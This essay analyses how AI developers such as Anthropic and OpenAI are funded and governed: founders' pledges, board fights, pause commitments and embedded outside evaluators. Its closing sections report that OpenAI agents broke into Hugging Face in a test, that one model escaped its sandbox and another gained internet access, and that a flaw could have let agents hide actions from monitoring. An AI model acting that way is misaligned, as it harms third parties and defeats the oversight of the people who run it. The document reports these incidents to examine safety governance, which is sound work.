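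Anthropic's seven founders have promised to give away 80% of their shares. That promise was worth $112 billion at the price in Anthropic's initial public offering (IPO), according to KSL's *Anthropic's record IPO raises hopes for a charitable windfall*. Anthropic is also putting 5% of its shares into a public benefit fund and matching its employees' donations at up to three to one. It counts about a fifth of its shares as dedicated to public benefit. That fifth would be worth between $220 billion and $300 billion at the IPO price, depending on whether the total includes shares that Anthropic has promised but not yet issued.

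The table shows how long these sums would support a developer of OpenAI's size. The column for operating costs uses $7.0 billion a month, which is what the developer would need if it had no revenue. The column for cash burn uses $3.75 billion a month, which is enough only if the developer also sells as much as OpenAI does.

| Source of money | Amount | Operating costs covered | Cash burn covered |
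|---|---|---|---|
| Open Philanthropy's 2017 grant | $30 million | 3 hours | 6 hours |
| OpenAI Foundation's grants in 2025 | $41 million | 4 hours | 8 hours |
| Donations to OpenAI in 2018, at most | $50 million | 5 hours | 10 hours |
| All donations to OpenAI through 2021 | $133 million | 14 hours | 1 day |
| OpenAI Foundation's grants for 2026–2027 | $1 billion | 4 days | 8 days |
| Anthropic founders' pledge at the IPO price | $112 billion | 16 months | 30 months |
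| OpenAI Foundation's stake at the end of 2025 | $167 billion | 24 months | 45 months |

A non-profit developer that raises tens of millions of dollars a year, as OpenAI did in 2018, could thus cover less than a day of a frontier company's spending. Even the Gates Foundation's entire endowment, which is smaller than $130 billion according to The New Indian Express' *From Carnegie to Claude*, would cover less than 19 months of OpenAI's operating costs.

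The new fortunes are large enough to matter, though. The OpenAI Foundation's stake and the Anthropic founders' pledge together come to $279 billion, almost exactly what OpenAI in July expected to burn. If donors had to supply one-eleventh of the cost, as in the worked example, their share of OpenAI's $856 billion computing bill would be $78 billion. The founders' pledge alone would cover that if investors advanced the rest, but those investors would want a say in how the developer behaved.

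The subsidies in the worked example also look more affordable. The OpenAI Foundation's stake would pay for the $15 billion-a-year programme for 11 years, or the $40 billion-a-year one for four. At least one charity could then afford the cost Gans calls "prohibitive", although in a market of a billion users the larger programme would use up the whole stake in five months.

Few of these donors have said they want to fund AGI development. The OpenAI Foundation's priorities include disease research, and charities working on global poverty and animal welfare hope for donations from Anthropic's staff. Nan Ransohoff of the payments company Stripe estimates in a blog post, cited by KSL, that AI wealth could add at least $37 billion a year to intended giving across all causes. If a tenth of that went to a socially minded developer, it would cover about two weeks of OpenAI's operating costs each year.

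### Wealth that depends on the race

Both of the largest fortunes are shares in companies that are trying to reach AGI first. *'Voluntary, revocable'* (Canelakes, 2026) points out that the size of Anthropic's giving depends on its share price. In October the founders' pledge was worth about $79 billion, which is 80% of the stock they held. *Anthropic's founders' 80% giving pledge could be worth nearly $80 billion* (Sataua, 2026) estimated that stock at $99 billion, using the last private price. The pledge had reached $112 billion by the IPO in November and was briefly worth about $150 billion at the first public trade. Prices can fall just as fast. Before the IPO, some investors cut their valuation of Anthropic from about $2 trillion to $1.5 trillion within a week. The pledge is also voluntary and revocable, so a funder can't borrow against it or plan around it.

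A slower race would probably shrink these fortunes. In September, Dario Amodei called on the industry to slow down so that safety research could catch up. Two months later, investors paid 34% more than the IPO price in the first trade of Anthropic's shares, according to figures in *Anthropic makes historic $2T debut on Wall Street* (Moran, 2026). Those investors presumably either didn't expect the industry to slow down or thought Anthropic would do well anyway.

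A slowdown that applied to everyone would let developers spend less on training while they kept selling their existing models. Anthropic made an operating profit of $974 million in the second quarter of 2026, and it might become more profitable if it no longer had to outspend its rivals. But it has $895 billion of commitments, and it would still owe much of that money for computing power it no longer needed.

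The problem is worse for a funder that uses its shares in a company to compete with that company. If the OpenAI Foundation financed a safer rival that succeeded enough to reduce OpenAI's value by a fifth, the foundation would lose $33 billion in addition to what it had spent. A foundation that cared only about reducing harm might accept the loss, but it would have less money left to support the rival.

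Selling the shares first would avoid this, but it isn't easy to sell so many. Anthropic's IPO raised $81.3 billion, a record according to CBS News' *Anthropic shares jump in Nasdaq trading debut after record IPO* (2026). The founders would have to sell more stock than that to turn their whole pledge into cash. Restrictions on early sales apply to them for up to a year after the IPO, and many employees can't sell or give away most of their shares until spring 2027. OpenAI's shares have no public market because it postponed its IPO until 2027.

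One argument for this arrangement is that holding the shares gives some protection to a funder who plans to join the race. If the race speeds up, developers need more money to compete, but the funder's shares are likely to rise. If it slows, the funder's wealth falls, but so does the cost of keeping up. The protection is weaker for a funder who plans to pay for safety research or subsidise users, because the cost of that work need not fall with share prices.

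### Could a smaller developer keep up?

All these comparisons assume that a socially minded developer has to spend about as much as its rivals. Anthropic's results are some evidence that such a developer could spend less. In the third quarter of 2026, Anthropic earned more than OpenAI with lower operating costs, although it had been far smaller a year earlier. But it still spent more than $5 billion a month. Even DeepSeek, a Chinese company known for training strong models cheaply, was close to raising $12 billion in October, according to Nairametrics. That is 90 times what OpenAI's non-profit received through 2021.

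A developer could save money by serving few users. Heffernan reports in *The 2030 Compute Landscape* that running models for users will take about two-thirds of all AI computing power in 2026, leaving about a third for training and research. Anthropic spent $8.95 billion on computing power and infrastructure in the first half of the year. If it split its computing power the same way, training and research cost it about $3 billion over those six months. At that rate, the OpenAI Foundation's stake would pay for nearly 28 years of computing power for a laboratory that did only research.

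However, the cost of staying at the frontier is rising. Heffernan cites estimates from the research group Epoch AI that the computing power used to train leading models has grown about fivefold a year since 2020, while computing performance per dollar has risen about 49% a year since 2023. At those rates, the cost of training a leading model would grow about 3.4-fold a year. If the research laboratory's bill grew that fast from $6 billion in its first year, the foundation's $167 billion would last a little over three years, not counting staff costs. After three years, rivals would be using almost 40 times as much computing power as a developer that started level with them but kept its budget fixed.

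Better algorithms let a developer get more from the same chips, but they close this gap only if larger rivals lack them. A small laboratory might keep a discovery secret for a while, but once those rivals learn of it, they can use it on their larger clusters, the advantage Sutskever saw in 2017.

More efficient algorithms help a developer more if it is willing to be a year or two behind. Suppose they cut the computing power needed for a given result to a third each year, and chips keep improving at their present rate. Matching a model that cost $10 billion to train would then cost $2.2 billion after one year and $500 million after two. A charity could afford that, but a for-profit developer would already have the product, and Gans expects competing at that stage to do the least good.

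The same savings would also make it harder to keep for-profit followers out if the socially minded developer reached AGI first. In the worked example, a follower's development cost would fall from 4 to less than 1 within a year, which is too low for a free, safe product to deter the follower.

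## Whether the mission survives the need for capital

Gans and Bueno de Mesquita and colleagues assume that each developer's goals stay the same throughout the race. But a developer that needs billions of dollars has to offer investors a share of its profits, and those investors gain if it worries less about harm.

In the worked example, a lone socially minded developer would earn 11 instead of 10 if it also sold the unrestricted product. Giving up its mission would therefore make it 10% more valuable, a gain of $85 billion at OpenAI's March 2026 valuation. If each unrestricted use caused 4 in harm, outsiders would lose 2 for every 1 the owners gained.

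Directors who put the mission first risk losing investors, staff and computing power all at once. Investors who want that extra 10% can refuse to fund the developer again, staff who own shares can leave for a competitor, and the companies that supply its computing power can cut it off.

### OpenAI's safeguards and the fight over Altman

When OpenAI first took investors' money in 2019, its non-profit kept control of the new company. *Not for Private Gain* lists the accompanying safeguards. Investors and employees signed agreements accepting that OpenAI's Charter came first, even if they lost some or all of their stakes. Only a minority of the non-profit's directors could hold a stake in the company, and those who did couldn't vote on decisions where investors' interests might conflict with the mission. If OpenAI built AGI, the non-profit would govern it.

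OpenAI also capped investors' returns, at up to 100 times their investment according to the Harvard Law Review's *Amoral Drift in AI Corporate Governance* (2025). Anything above the cap went to the non-profit. A $1 billion investment capped at that multiple could earn $100 billion. The cap would have kept investors from owning most of the wealth AGI might create. But an investor far below the cap gains from every extra dollar of profit, as an ordinary shareholder does, so the cap gave investors little reason to be patient about safety.

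In November 2023 the non-profit's directors used their main power by dismissing Altman. They had no shareholders to answer to and no duty to make money. But employees threatened to resign in large numbers, Microsoft promised jobs to all of them, and Altman was back within a week.

*Amoral Drift in AI Corporate Governance* attributes the defeat to "superstakeholders", employees and suppliers who own a share of future profits and whom the company can't do without. After Altman's dismissal, outside investors began pulling out of deals to buy employees' shares and considered valuing the company at zero. After he returned, employees could sell shares in February 2024 at a valuation of $80 billion, up from $29 billion the year before. An employee whose shares had been worth $1 million could therefore expect about $2.8 million if Altman returned and possibly nothing if he didn't.

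Microsoft could influence OpenAI without a board seat because OpenAI depended on its servers. Altman had once told an interviewer that OpenAI's work would be "effectively paralyzed" if Microsoft cut them off.

The directors had the legal right to dismiss Altman, but they couldn't make anyone stay and work for his replacement. A non-profit without researchers or computers would have had no influence over AGI, so they had a strong reason to give in, and everyone involved could see it. A developer that threatens to price below cost has the same problem when its rival knows the developer won't want to carry out the threat.

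Money may not have been the employees' main motive. Some presumably trusted Altman, or thought he served the mission better than the board did. The Harvard chapter calls its own account speculative. One former director said the board had dismissed Altman to make OpenAI better able to achieve its mission. Former directors later testified that Altman had misled them (Fortune, 2026).

*AI Corporate Governance and Ben & Jerry's Risk* (Fried and Reiter, 2026) reports that all but one of the original directors left afterwards. Their replacements came mostly from government and the technology industry. Many of the most safety-minded researchers also eventually left to start companies that could compete with OpenAI.

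### What the non-profit kept

In 2024 OpenAI announced a plan to simplify its structure, reportedly to satisfy investors. The for-profit company would take control of OpenAI's operations and become a public benefit corporation, a type of company that can weigh a stated public purpose against profit. The non-profit would receive shares in it and do charitable work in areas such as health care, education and science.

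*Not for Private Gain*, the open letter to the attorneys general of California and Delaware, argued that no sum of money would serve the non-profit's purpose as well as control of a leading AI company. It also pointed out that the attorneys general could sue under the existing structure if the directors neglected the public. Under the plan, only shareholders could challenge how the new company's directors balanced profit against the public benefit, and they would usually want more profit. *The Promise and Perils of Nontraditional Corporate AI Governance* (McDonnell and Rozenshtein, 2024) had already called benefit-corporation status a "fig leaf".

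In May 2025 OpenAI said that its non-profit would stay in control after all. The company completed a revised conversion that October, after about a year of negotiation with the two attorneys general, according to law class slides by Gadinis (2026). The non-profit, now the OpenAI Foundation, exchanged its claim to profits above the caps for about 26% of the company in ordinary shares, plus rights to more. It kept the power to appoint and remove the company's directors. Those directors must consider only the mission on safety and security questions, and a committee of the foundation can halt the release of a model.

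Experts disagree about whether OpenAI's mission or its investors prevailed. Gadinis's slides sum up the conversion as "Mission authority yields to capital." Fried and Reiter think that OpenAI tried to curb its mission-minded directors and largely failed, because its origins as a charity left it under the supervision of California and Delaware. Both may be right, since the foundation's directors have strong formal powers but may hesitate to use them after most of the directors who fired Sam Altman in 2023 lost their seats.

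The foundation's shares also give it a new reason to hesitate before halting a model. Its stake in OpenAI was worth $167 billion at the end of 2025. If halting a model cut OpenAI's value by 5%, the stake would lose more than $8 billion, eight times what the foundation has committed to grants for 2026 and 2027.

No court has settled whether the conversion was consistent with OpenAI's original purpose. The jury that rejected Musk's claims in May 2026 decided only that he had sued too late. The attorneys general therefore remain best placed to enforce the terms they negotiated.

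OpenAI has also put off selling shares to the public. In September 2026 Altman said it wouldn't list that year, citing AI safety (Berkowitz and Phifer, 2026, *OpenAI delaying IPO amid AI safety concerns, Sam Altman says*). The delay may have suited the business too. Greg Brockman, OpenAI's president, described the first two quarters of 2026 as "pretty rough". In November he agreed that the company would be ready to list in 2027 (Perez, 2026, *OpenAI president Greg Brockman says company could be IPO ready in 2027*). Staying private keeps public shareholders out, but it doesn't reduce the influence of the staff and suppliers who defeated the board in 2023.

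### Anthropic's trust and its founders

Anthropic's founders, who had worked at OpenAI, chose a different design in 2021. They set up a public benefit corporation, whose directors must balance shareholders' financial interests, the interests of people the company affects, and the responsible development of AI for humanity's long-term benefit. This allows directors to put safety ahead of profit, but the public can't make them do so. Anthropic's *The Long-Term Benefit Trust* explains that the company wanted more protection, so it created a trust to choose some of the directors.

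The trust's five trustees have no financial interest in Anthropic, serve one-year terms and elect one another. They hold a special class of shares that carries no right to profits but lets them elect directors, at first one out of five and later a majority. Harvard Law School Forum on Corporate Governance's *Anthropic Long-Term Benefit Trust* (2023), written by Anthropic's outside lawyers, adds that the trustees receive advance notice of some major decisions. The Tech Portal reported that the trust has elected four of seven directors since Anthropic listed its shares in November 2026.

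The trustees face little pressure to be strict. According to Anthropic's lawyers, the company and large, long-standing groups of shareholders can sue them. The Harvard chapter calls this odd for a body meant to restrain the pursuit of profit. Shareholders might sue trustees who harmed the company, but probably not trustees who let it do something profitable and unsafe.

Before the listing, a large enough majority of shareholders could also remove the trustees' power. Fried and Reiter call this a "kill switch", while Anthropic calls it a "failsafe". AI Lab Watch complained in *Maybe Anthropic's Long-Term Benefit Trust is powerless* that Anthropic hadn't published the details or shown that the trust could do anything shareholders disliked.

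Anthropic's *Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026), which it filed in October to sell shares to the public, revealed that its seven founders jointly hold a single share with 50.1% of the votes on most matters. Those matters include the election of the directors whom the trust doesn't choose. Employees hold another class of shares with votes on a few specified matters. In *Anthropic Files Its S-1*, Mowshowitz (2026) interprets the filing to mean that the founders and employees can together overrule the trust.

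If he is right, the people who can override Anthropic's guardians are its own founders and staff. Many of them joined because they cared about safety, but they also own a lot of stock. They are superstakeholders, and this time they have votes as well as the ability to leave. The founders have pledged to give away 80% of their shares, which weakens their personal interest in a high share price, though the causes they want to support would still benefit from one.

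This arrangement may not last. According to International Business Times' *Anthropic IPO Filing Warns of Uninsurable Catastrophic AI Incident*, if fewer than three founders remain in the group that holds their joint share, a 450-day transition begins after 90 days, and the founders' and employees' special shares then disappear. Mowshowitz expects the trust to run Anthropic once enough founders have left. He doubts that the trust will make much difference to safety, because it looks to him like a body chosen for good corporate governance in general.

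This design gives public shareholders little say, which addresses what the economists Oliver Hart and Luigi Zingales call "amoral drift". Suppose a company that sells only safe AI is worth 10 a share. A bidder offers 10.5, planning to raise the value to 11 by also selling the unrestricted product. Every shareholder would give up 2 a share to avoid being responsible for that change, so a sole owner would refuse the offer. But a shareholder whose decision has only a 1% chance of affecting the outcome weighs a gain of 0.5 against 0.02 (1% of 2) and sells. If all the shareholders reason this way, the bidder gets the company even though none of them wanted that result.

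Hart and Zingales suggest giving some shares more votes than others, or setting up a board that chooses its own members, like a charitable foundation's. Anthropic has done something close to both. The Harvard chapter argues that such protections guard against the wrong people, because staff and suppliers have more power over an AI company than its ordinary shareholders do.

Amazon and Google, which both supply Anthropic, each held a stake worth more than $100 billion at the listing price, and Anthropic has relied on Amazon as its main partner for training models. Such partners mostly hold non-voting shares, which limits their formal power, but Microsoft's experience in 2023 suggests that a supplier can get what it wants without votes.

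### The promise to pause

Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy sets out the safeguards the company intends to have in place as its models become more powerful. In a February 2026 revision, the company dropped its promise to pause development if those safeguards were inadequate. According to Semafor's *Anthropic eases AI safety restrictions to avoid slowing development* (2026), Anthropic would no longer pause if it lacked a significant lead over a competitor.

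The argument for this change is that a company that pauses while its rivals are close behind loses its lead without making the world safer. Anthropic took a similar position in its filing that October. As Mowshowitz reads it, Anthropic will let outside evaluators work inside the company whatever its rivals do, but will slow down only if the whole industry does. McDonnell and Rozenshtein made the same argument in 2024, writing that caution at OpenAI or Anthropic "does no good" if Microsoft or Google race ahead.

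Mowshowitz is more critical. He thinks Anthropic used the filing to play down both the danger and its own willingness to make real sacrifices for safety. He also points out that Anthropic's main business plan is to have AI improve AI, and that the company expects to lose to its rivals if it can't do this.

The race models give some support to each side. In Li Gan's model of a three-company race (not to be confused with Joshua Gans's model), one company's restraint achieves only about a quarter of what a common rule would. But in the two-team race described earlier, a leader that maintains full safety with its rival close behind cuts the chance of disaster from 70% to 30%, even though it loses. A promise to pause only with a large lead doesn't apply in that race, because it lapses when competitors are close, which is when the temptation to cut corners is greatest.

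The new condition also gives rivals no reason to slow down. A promise to pause if they did too might encourage them to pause, since each would know that it wouldn't lose the race by doing so. And a rival that saw Anthropic change its policy has some reason to expect that it could change it again. The most encouraging result in the 2026 model depends on rivals believing a firm's commitment to caution.

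The Harvard chapter had expected the trust to gain the right to choose most of Anthropic's directors by 2025. Investors therefore don't seem to have forced the change on the people responsible for the mission. The stated reason was competition, which can push a developer away from its original aims even if everyone inside still believes in them.

Amodei sounded less conditional on the day Anthropic's shares began trading. In a message reproduced in Hindustan Times' *Anthropic CEO vows not to compromise on AI safety after record IPO*, he promised to take as long as necessary to be confident that Anthropic's systems were safe and under human control, and said the company would "not bend to either business or political pressure." He didn't say what Anthropic would do if its rivals carried on. Public shareholders could neither vote the founders out for keeping the promise nor hold them to it.

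Anthropic will sometimes give up revenue for its principles. After it opposed the use of AI for mass domestic surveillance and fully autonomous weapons, the US government moved to restrict its government business, according to Financial Express' *From AI safety startup to Wall Street* (2026). Anthropic largely won one court case in August 2026, but in September an appeals court upheld a separate decision to label it a supply-chain risk. The dispute is weak evidence about what Anthropic would do if its survival were at stake, because investors raised its valuation from $380 billion to $965 billion between February and May of that year.

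### Too weak or too reckless

Most critics of these structures expect mission-minded directors to do too little. Fried and Reiter accept that risk, but argue that the directors may also do too much. Directors can't be paid according to how well they serve a mission as vague as benefiting humanity, and investors can't replace them. They may therefore take drastic steps that hurt both investors and the mission, which Fried and Reiter call "double trouble".

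The only earlier company found to have independent guardians of its social mission is the ice cream maker Ben & Jerry's. When Unilever bought the company in 2000, it agreed to a board of independent directors who would choose their own successors and could overrule Unilever to protect that mission. Unilever kept control of operations and finances. The two sides settled their disagreements in private for about twenty years.

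In July 2021 Ben & Jerry's directors announced, against Unilever's wishes, that the company wouldn't renew its Israeli licensee's contract, because they thought selling ice cream there was inconsistent with the company's mission. Several US states sold their Unilever investments, and Unilever lost billions of dollars in market value. In 2022 Unilever gave the licensee everything it needed to sell the ice cream indefinitely in Israel and the territories Israel controls, so the directors' decision ended up prolonging the sales they wanted to end.

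Fried and Reiter see the same pattern at OpenAI, where the attempt to remove Altman threatened the investors' interests and ended with safety-minded directors and researchers leaving. (Fried has been an expert witness in a confidential arbitration connected to one of the disputes in the paper.) They predict that few companies will choose guardians whom investors can't remove. They expect a kill switch like Anthropic's to make a disaster less likely, but also to make it more likely that the guardians do too little.

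Two cases are too few to show how often such boards fail, and lawyers dispute what the first one shows. *Social Mission Impossible* (2024) argues that structures like Ben & Jerry's leave the social mission exposed to a parent company that nobody can keep in check. On that view, the directors needed more protection from Unilever.

The directors in both cases had the right to make a decision but depended on other people to carry it out. Unilever could go around the Ben & Jerry's board because it ran the business, and OpenAI's staff could undo Altman's dismissal by threatening to leave. The same events therefore fit both the claim that such directors are too weak and the claim that they are too reckless. These claims call for different remedies, because directors who are too weak need their own money, computing power and loyal staff, while giving those resources to reckless directors would let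 them do more damage.

Anthropic's history so far fits the first explanation better. Its trust and its investors have not fought publicly, as Fried and Reiter would expect with a kill switch. Anthropic has also dropped its pause pledge, the sort of gradual retreat that both they and the Harvard chapter predict. But its stand against the government is evidence against the chapter's stronger claim that drift towards maximising profit may be inevitable.

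### When purpose helps a business

*Purpose and Nonprofit Enterprise* (Hwang and Lund, 2025), which opens with Anthropic, is more hopeful. It seeks to explain why businesses under charitable control do well in so many industries, despite having no shareholders to keep managers honest. Its examples include the brewer Carlsberg, the watchmaker Rolex and the furniture company IKEA. Hwang and Lund argue that a clear purpose can partly replace shareholders by directing managers and motivating staff. It may also make a company more stable.

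Studies of foundation-owned businesses, which are common in Denmark, give this some support. According to McDonnell and Rozenshtein's summary, these companies usually perform about as well financially as ordinary ones, often with somewhat less risk. The more limited evidence on their social effects is also fairly favourable.

Anthropic's growth fits the theory, since the company overtook OpenAI in revenue while a trust was electing some of Anthropic's directors. But OpenAI's value also rose sharply after 2023, as it loosened its original commitments, so commercial success can't show which company has kept its purpose.

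In many of these examples, the charity's purpose doesn't conflict with making money. Carlsberg's foundation spends its dividends on science, so the more beer the company sells, the more research the foundation can pay for. Fried and Reiter make a similar point about the chocolate maker Hershey and the drug company Novo Nordisk, whose controlling charities want much the same things as other investors. Patagonia and Bosch have no outside investors whose interests could conflict with the company's purpose.

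A socially minded AI developer has to turn down profitable sales. A foundation that wanted money for medical research would sell both the safe and the unrestricted product, while one that wanted to prevent harm would sell only the safe one. OpenAI's 2024 plan would have moved it towards the first kind, with the company making money and the non-profit spending its share on good causes. That would have removed much of the conflict with investors by changing the non-profit's job from preventing harm to funding good causes. The 2025 agreement leaves the foundation with both jobs, which will sometimes conflict.

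A company's purpose can also fail to constrain it because the people who care most about that purpose are the most likely to leave when the company strays from it. Hwang and Lund count on committed staff to support an organisation's purpose. At OpenAI, some committed staff left and founded Anthropic, and others left after 2023. Each departure may strengthen safety work elsewhere, but it leaves fewer people at the original company to object to the next change, and it can also create a competitor.

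### Making the mission harder to abandon

The Harvard chapter discusses ways to pay staff and raise money without creating superstakeholders. For example, a company could give employees more shares if it met safety targets over three years, and fewer if accidents happened. The chapter suggests having an outside body, like Anthropic's trust, measure safety. Three years may be too short, though, if the damage appears only decades later.

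The developer could also issue a bond that it has to repay only if it fails to meet its social goals. In the worked example, donors had to contribute slightly more than 1 per potential user for a socially minded developer to win the race. If they lent that money on condition that the developer repay it if it ever sold an unrestricted product, the loan would help the developer win the race and then protect its mission. Selling an unrestricted product would bring in an extra 1 but trigger a repayment of more than 1, so even a developer that had come to care only about profit would do better not to sell one.

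A bond of 1 would be too small if some users valued the unrestricted product at up to 8 more than the safe one, rather than up to 4 more, because selling it would then bring in an extra 2. The donors would also have to define an unrestricted product clearly enough for a court to recognise one. According to the chapter, the main obstacle is that too few people would buy such bonds. The new fortunes from AI could pay for some, but most of that wealth is in shares of the companies that the bonds would restrain.

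McDonnell and Rozenshtein propose that governments reward developers with strong safety governance. Such a developer might get lighter regulation or preference for public contracts in return for giving the government one or a few seats on its board. In the most extreme version, only companies with an approved structure could develop AI in a country, which would remove ordinary for-profit rivals there. McDonnell and Rozenshtein doubt that anyone yet knows which structures deserve such treatment, and warn that relying on them could lull regulators into overseeing these companies too little.

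## How profit-seeking rivals have responded to mission-driven developers

In the models, a for-profit developer may respond to a mission-driven one by carrying on as before, speeding up or becoming more careful. In the earlier race example, a firm slowed down when its only competitor committed to caution, but three for-profit firms barely reacted when a cautious developer joined them. In Li Gan's model, a company may even speed up when another slows down slightly.

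There is some evidence of each response in AI's recent history. OpenAI and Anthropic are the closest examples of socially minded developers, although both also have to make money. It is usually easier to see what their rivals did next than to show why they did it.

### Google speeds up

OpenAI released ChatGPT on November 30, 2022. About three weeks later, SiliconANGLE (2022) relayed a New York Times report that Google saw such tools as a "code red" threat to its search engine, and that its chief executive, Sundar Pichai, had changed several groups' plans in response. 9to5Google's *Google at 'code red' over ChatGPT* adds that Google moved teams onto new AI prototypes and products ahead of a conference expected in May. Tabahriti's *Google called on cofounders Larry Page and Sergey Brin in ChatGPT fightback* reports that Google also asked its founders for help.

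Google already had its own chatbots but had kept them from the public because it worried that they would behave unethically or violate social norms, according to Tech Newsday's *Google issues Code Red over Microsoft investment in OpenAI*. After ChatGPT, Google planned to demonstrate a search engine with a chatbot, and in February 2023 it announced a chatbot called Bard. ChatGPT therefore seems to have affected Google's willingness to release chatbots more than its ability to build them.

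Google also had a commercial reason to wait. Android Authority's *Google might be hitting the panic button to protect Search from ChatGPT* points out that a chatbot from Google could take business from Google's own search advertising. Vickers gave the same reason why an established monopolist would invest less than a challenger. Once ChatGPT threatened that advertising anyway, Google had less to gain by waiting.

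The case that ChatGPT caused the change is fairly strong, because Google acted within weeks and news reports give ChatGPT as the reason. But the reports mostly repeat the New York Times, so they amount to little more than one source. They also don't suggest that Google cared about OpenAI's mission. A for-profit start-up with an equally popular chatbot would presumably have caused the same alarm, and one might well have appeared within a year or two, so OpenAI's contribution was to cause that alarm sooner.

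Three years later, in December 2025, Altman declared his own "code red" as Google's Gemini models gained ground. Fortune (2025) reported that he promised staff a new reasoning model the following week that had beaten Gemini 3 in internal tests. In Fortune's view, OpenAI could not risk slowing down because it was counting on raising another $100 billion and needed more subscription revenue to satisfy investors. This need for capital made OpenAI more sensitive to the race it had helped to start.

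### Rivals copy a safety policy

In September 2023 Anthropic published its Responsible Scaling Policy, which tied stronger safeguards to more dangerous capabilities. OpenAI followed with its Preparedness Framework that December, and Google DeepMind with its Frontier Safety Framework in May 2024. A few days later, at a summit in Seoul, 16 companies promised to publish similar frameworks, including Meta, xAI and the Chinese developer Zhipu (now Z.ai). Meta published its framework in February 2025, and xAI published a draft the same month.

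The order suggests that rivals copied Anthropic, but others were also pushing them in that direction. ARC Evals, the non-profit now called METR, was promoting the idea, and the British government asked leading developers to publish their safety policies before its November 2023 summit. The White House was collecting voluntary promises, and 16 companies (not the same 16 as in Seoul) had made them by August 2024, according to FedScoop's *OpenAI, Anthropic enter AI agreements with US AI Safety Institute*. Anthropic and OpenAI had just gone further by agreeing to let a US government institute test major new models before and after release.

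The other companies faced many pressures at once, so nobody can say how much later they would have acted without Anthropic. Anthropic probably helped most by providing a detailed example, since a policy is easier to adopt once a competitor has worked it out and survived using it.

A safety framework has little effect on a company until it forbids something the company wants to do. In April 2025, OpenAI said it might relax its requirements if another developer released a high-risk system without comparable safeguards. Ten months later, Anthropic dropped its pledge to pause. Both companies still have frameworks, but some of their strongest promises now depend on what competitors do.

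The spread of these frameworks is only a weak test of the prediction by Bueno de Mesquita and colleagues. In their model, rivals slow down because one firm has convincingly committed to spending less on speed. A company that publishes a framework may still spend as much on speed as before, and it can rewrite the framework later.

### OpenAI matches a pledge, in part

In September 2026, a rival matched one of Anthropic's safety commitments within a day. *Anthropic grants outside evaluators permanent access to the company* (Nolan, 2026) reported on September 12 that Dario Amodei had called for a slower race and opened Anthropic to outside evaluators. The evaluators would have "employee-level access", enough to check whether Anthropic followed its safety measures, report on incidents and assess models during training. OpenAI's Sam Altman replied that this was "a great idea, and we will do the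 same", according to The Guardian's *We must slow the pace*.

Because Altman named Amodei and adopted his proposal, the influence is clearer here than in the spread of safety frameworks. But OpenAI also had its own reasons. In July its agents had broken into the AI company Hugging Face during a cybersecurity test, which alarmed the public. OpenAI had also supported outside tests of unreleased models since GPT-4, and in August 2025 it and Anthropic announced that they had tested each other's public models, as PYMNTS's *Anthropic and OpenAI Evaluate Safety of Each Other's AI Models* reported. Amodei's essay probably affected when OpenAI made its promise and how much access it offered, but it seems likely that OpenAI would have expanded outside testing to some extent without it.

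Other developers made a looser promise in a voluntary White House accord, which executives of Google, Meta, Nvidia and SpaceXAI (also known as xAI) signed on September 29 alongside OpenAI and Anthropic. The signatories agreed to work with "an independent external auditor or evaluator", according to NPR's *This is how evaluators test if an AI model is safe* (2026). Because the president was involved, it is hard to attribute the other companies' signatures to Anthropic's influence.

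Anthropic and OpenAI, which had promised the most, then bargained over the details. Reuters' *Behind AI industry's call for independent reviews* reports, citing unnamed sources, that as recently as October 5 both wanted strict editorial control over what evaluators published, because they feared evaluators might carry trade secrets to competitors. Anthropic replied that this didn't describe all its discussions and that evaluators it had worked with before controlled their own conclusions, but it kept a right to approve reports from new firms. OpenAI said it wanted only to remove confidential information.

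Anthropic's first choice of evaluator, the consultancy Accenture, also drew criticism. Anthropic pays Accenture for the work, and the two companies already run a joint business group. Tom's Guide's *OpenAI and Anthropic have a plan to stop AI from going rogue* notes that a group of evaluators had published an open letter against such ties.

On November 16 OpenAI announced agreements with four organisations. OpenAI's *Our first phase of embedded assessments* includes rules on resolving disputes and disclosing conflicts of interest. The table summarises the terms as Zvi Mowshowitz quotes them in *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*. Mother Jones criticised the terms in *OpenAI's "independent assessment" doesn't look independent at all* (2026).

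| Evaluator | What it will examine | Main limits |
|---|---|---|
| Apollo Research | Whether models work covertly against their developers, and whether OpenAI would notice | Four months; OpenAI selects the staff it can talk to |
| METR | Misbehaviour in OpenAI's largest run of reinforcement learning, which is training by reward | One training run in the first phase |
| Transluce | The quality of OpenAI's own alignment tests | Six weeks; no publication of results about internal-only models |
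| Goodfire | What happens inside models during training | Mainly serves OpenAI's own researchers |

These terms give evaluators less access than employees have. Sydney Von Arx of the safety group Nightingale said in Boise State Public Radio's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026) that evaluators can't read staff conversations on Slack. Mowshowitz adds that none of the four projects checks whether OpenAI keeps its own safety commitments, one of the jobs Amodei had described. Tomek Korbak, one of three safety researchers whom OpenAI had recently fired, called Altman's September promise "an awkward overpromise". OpenAI answered that embedded evaluation has no standards yet and that the company expects to deepen these relationships.

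The agreements still improve on what came before. The outside team that investigated the Hugging Face attack spent a total of six days at OpenAI and had to rely heavily on AI agents to read the records. Apollo will have six people there for four months. OpenAI can't demand a redaction just because a finding is unfavourable, and Apollo can tell readers how the redactions affect its conclusions. Apollo Research's *A Pilot Towards Embedded Evaluations* (2026) treats this last right as essential to the deal.

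According to Mowshowitz, OpenAI presented the agreements as fulfilling the White House accord and didn't mention Altman's pledge. If OpenAI now measures itself against the accord, a weak industry-wide promise has replaced a strong one made by two companies.

Outside evaluators could affect the race between developers as well as the company they examine. Fudenberg and Koh found that developers cooperate less easily when they can hide their progress. An evaluator who could see all of a company's work would be able to tell competitors that it had slowed down as promised, but one who sees a single training run can't, because the company might be racing ahead on others.

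### Carrying on through the pauses

*OpenAI Is Slowing Down Its AI Training* (Heath, 2026) reported in August that OpenAI had also paused frontier training that summer and moved resources to safety after an unreleased model escaped its sandbox, the closed environment meant to contain it. In September, another research model used a configuration error to get limited internet access, and OpenAI again paused training of its most capable models. The company resumed training on October 1, according to The Straits Times' *OpenAI resumes frontier AI training after security overhaul* (2026). Anthropic paused some of its training in the same period.

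OpenAI's pauses came after failures in its own systems, so they are little evidence of whether one developer's restraint leads others to hold back, but they do show that a leading company will stop for a few weeks to fix a specific problem. During the September pause, OpenAI had teams of AI agents try to break out of their restricted environments and repaired the flaws they found. On October 22, after training had resumed, METR and Redwood Research, another safety group, described further weaknesses from a review earlier in the year. One could have let agents prevent hundreds of their actions from being monitored. OpenAI said it had fixed the weaknesses that affected its production safeguards, but the reviewers hadn't verified this.

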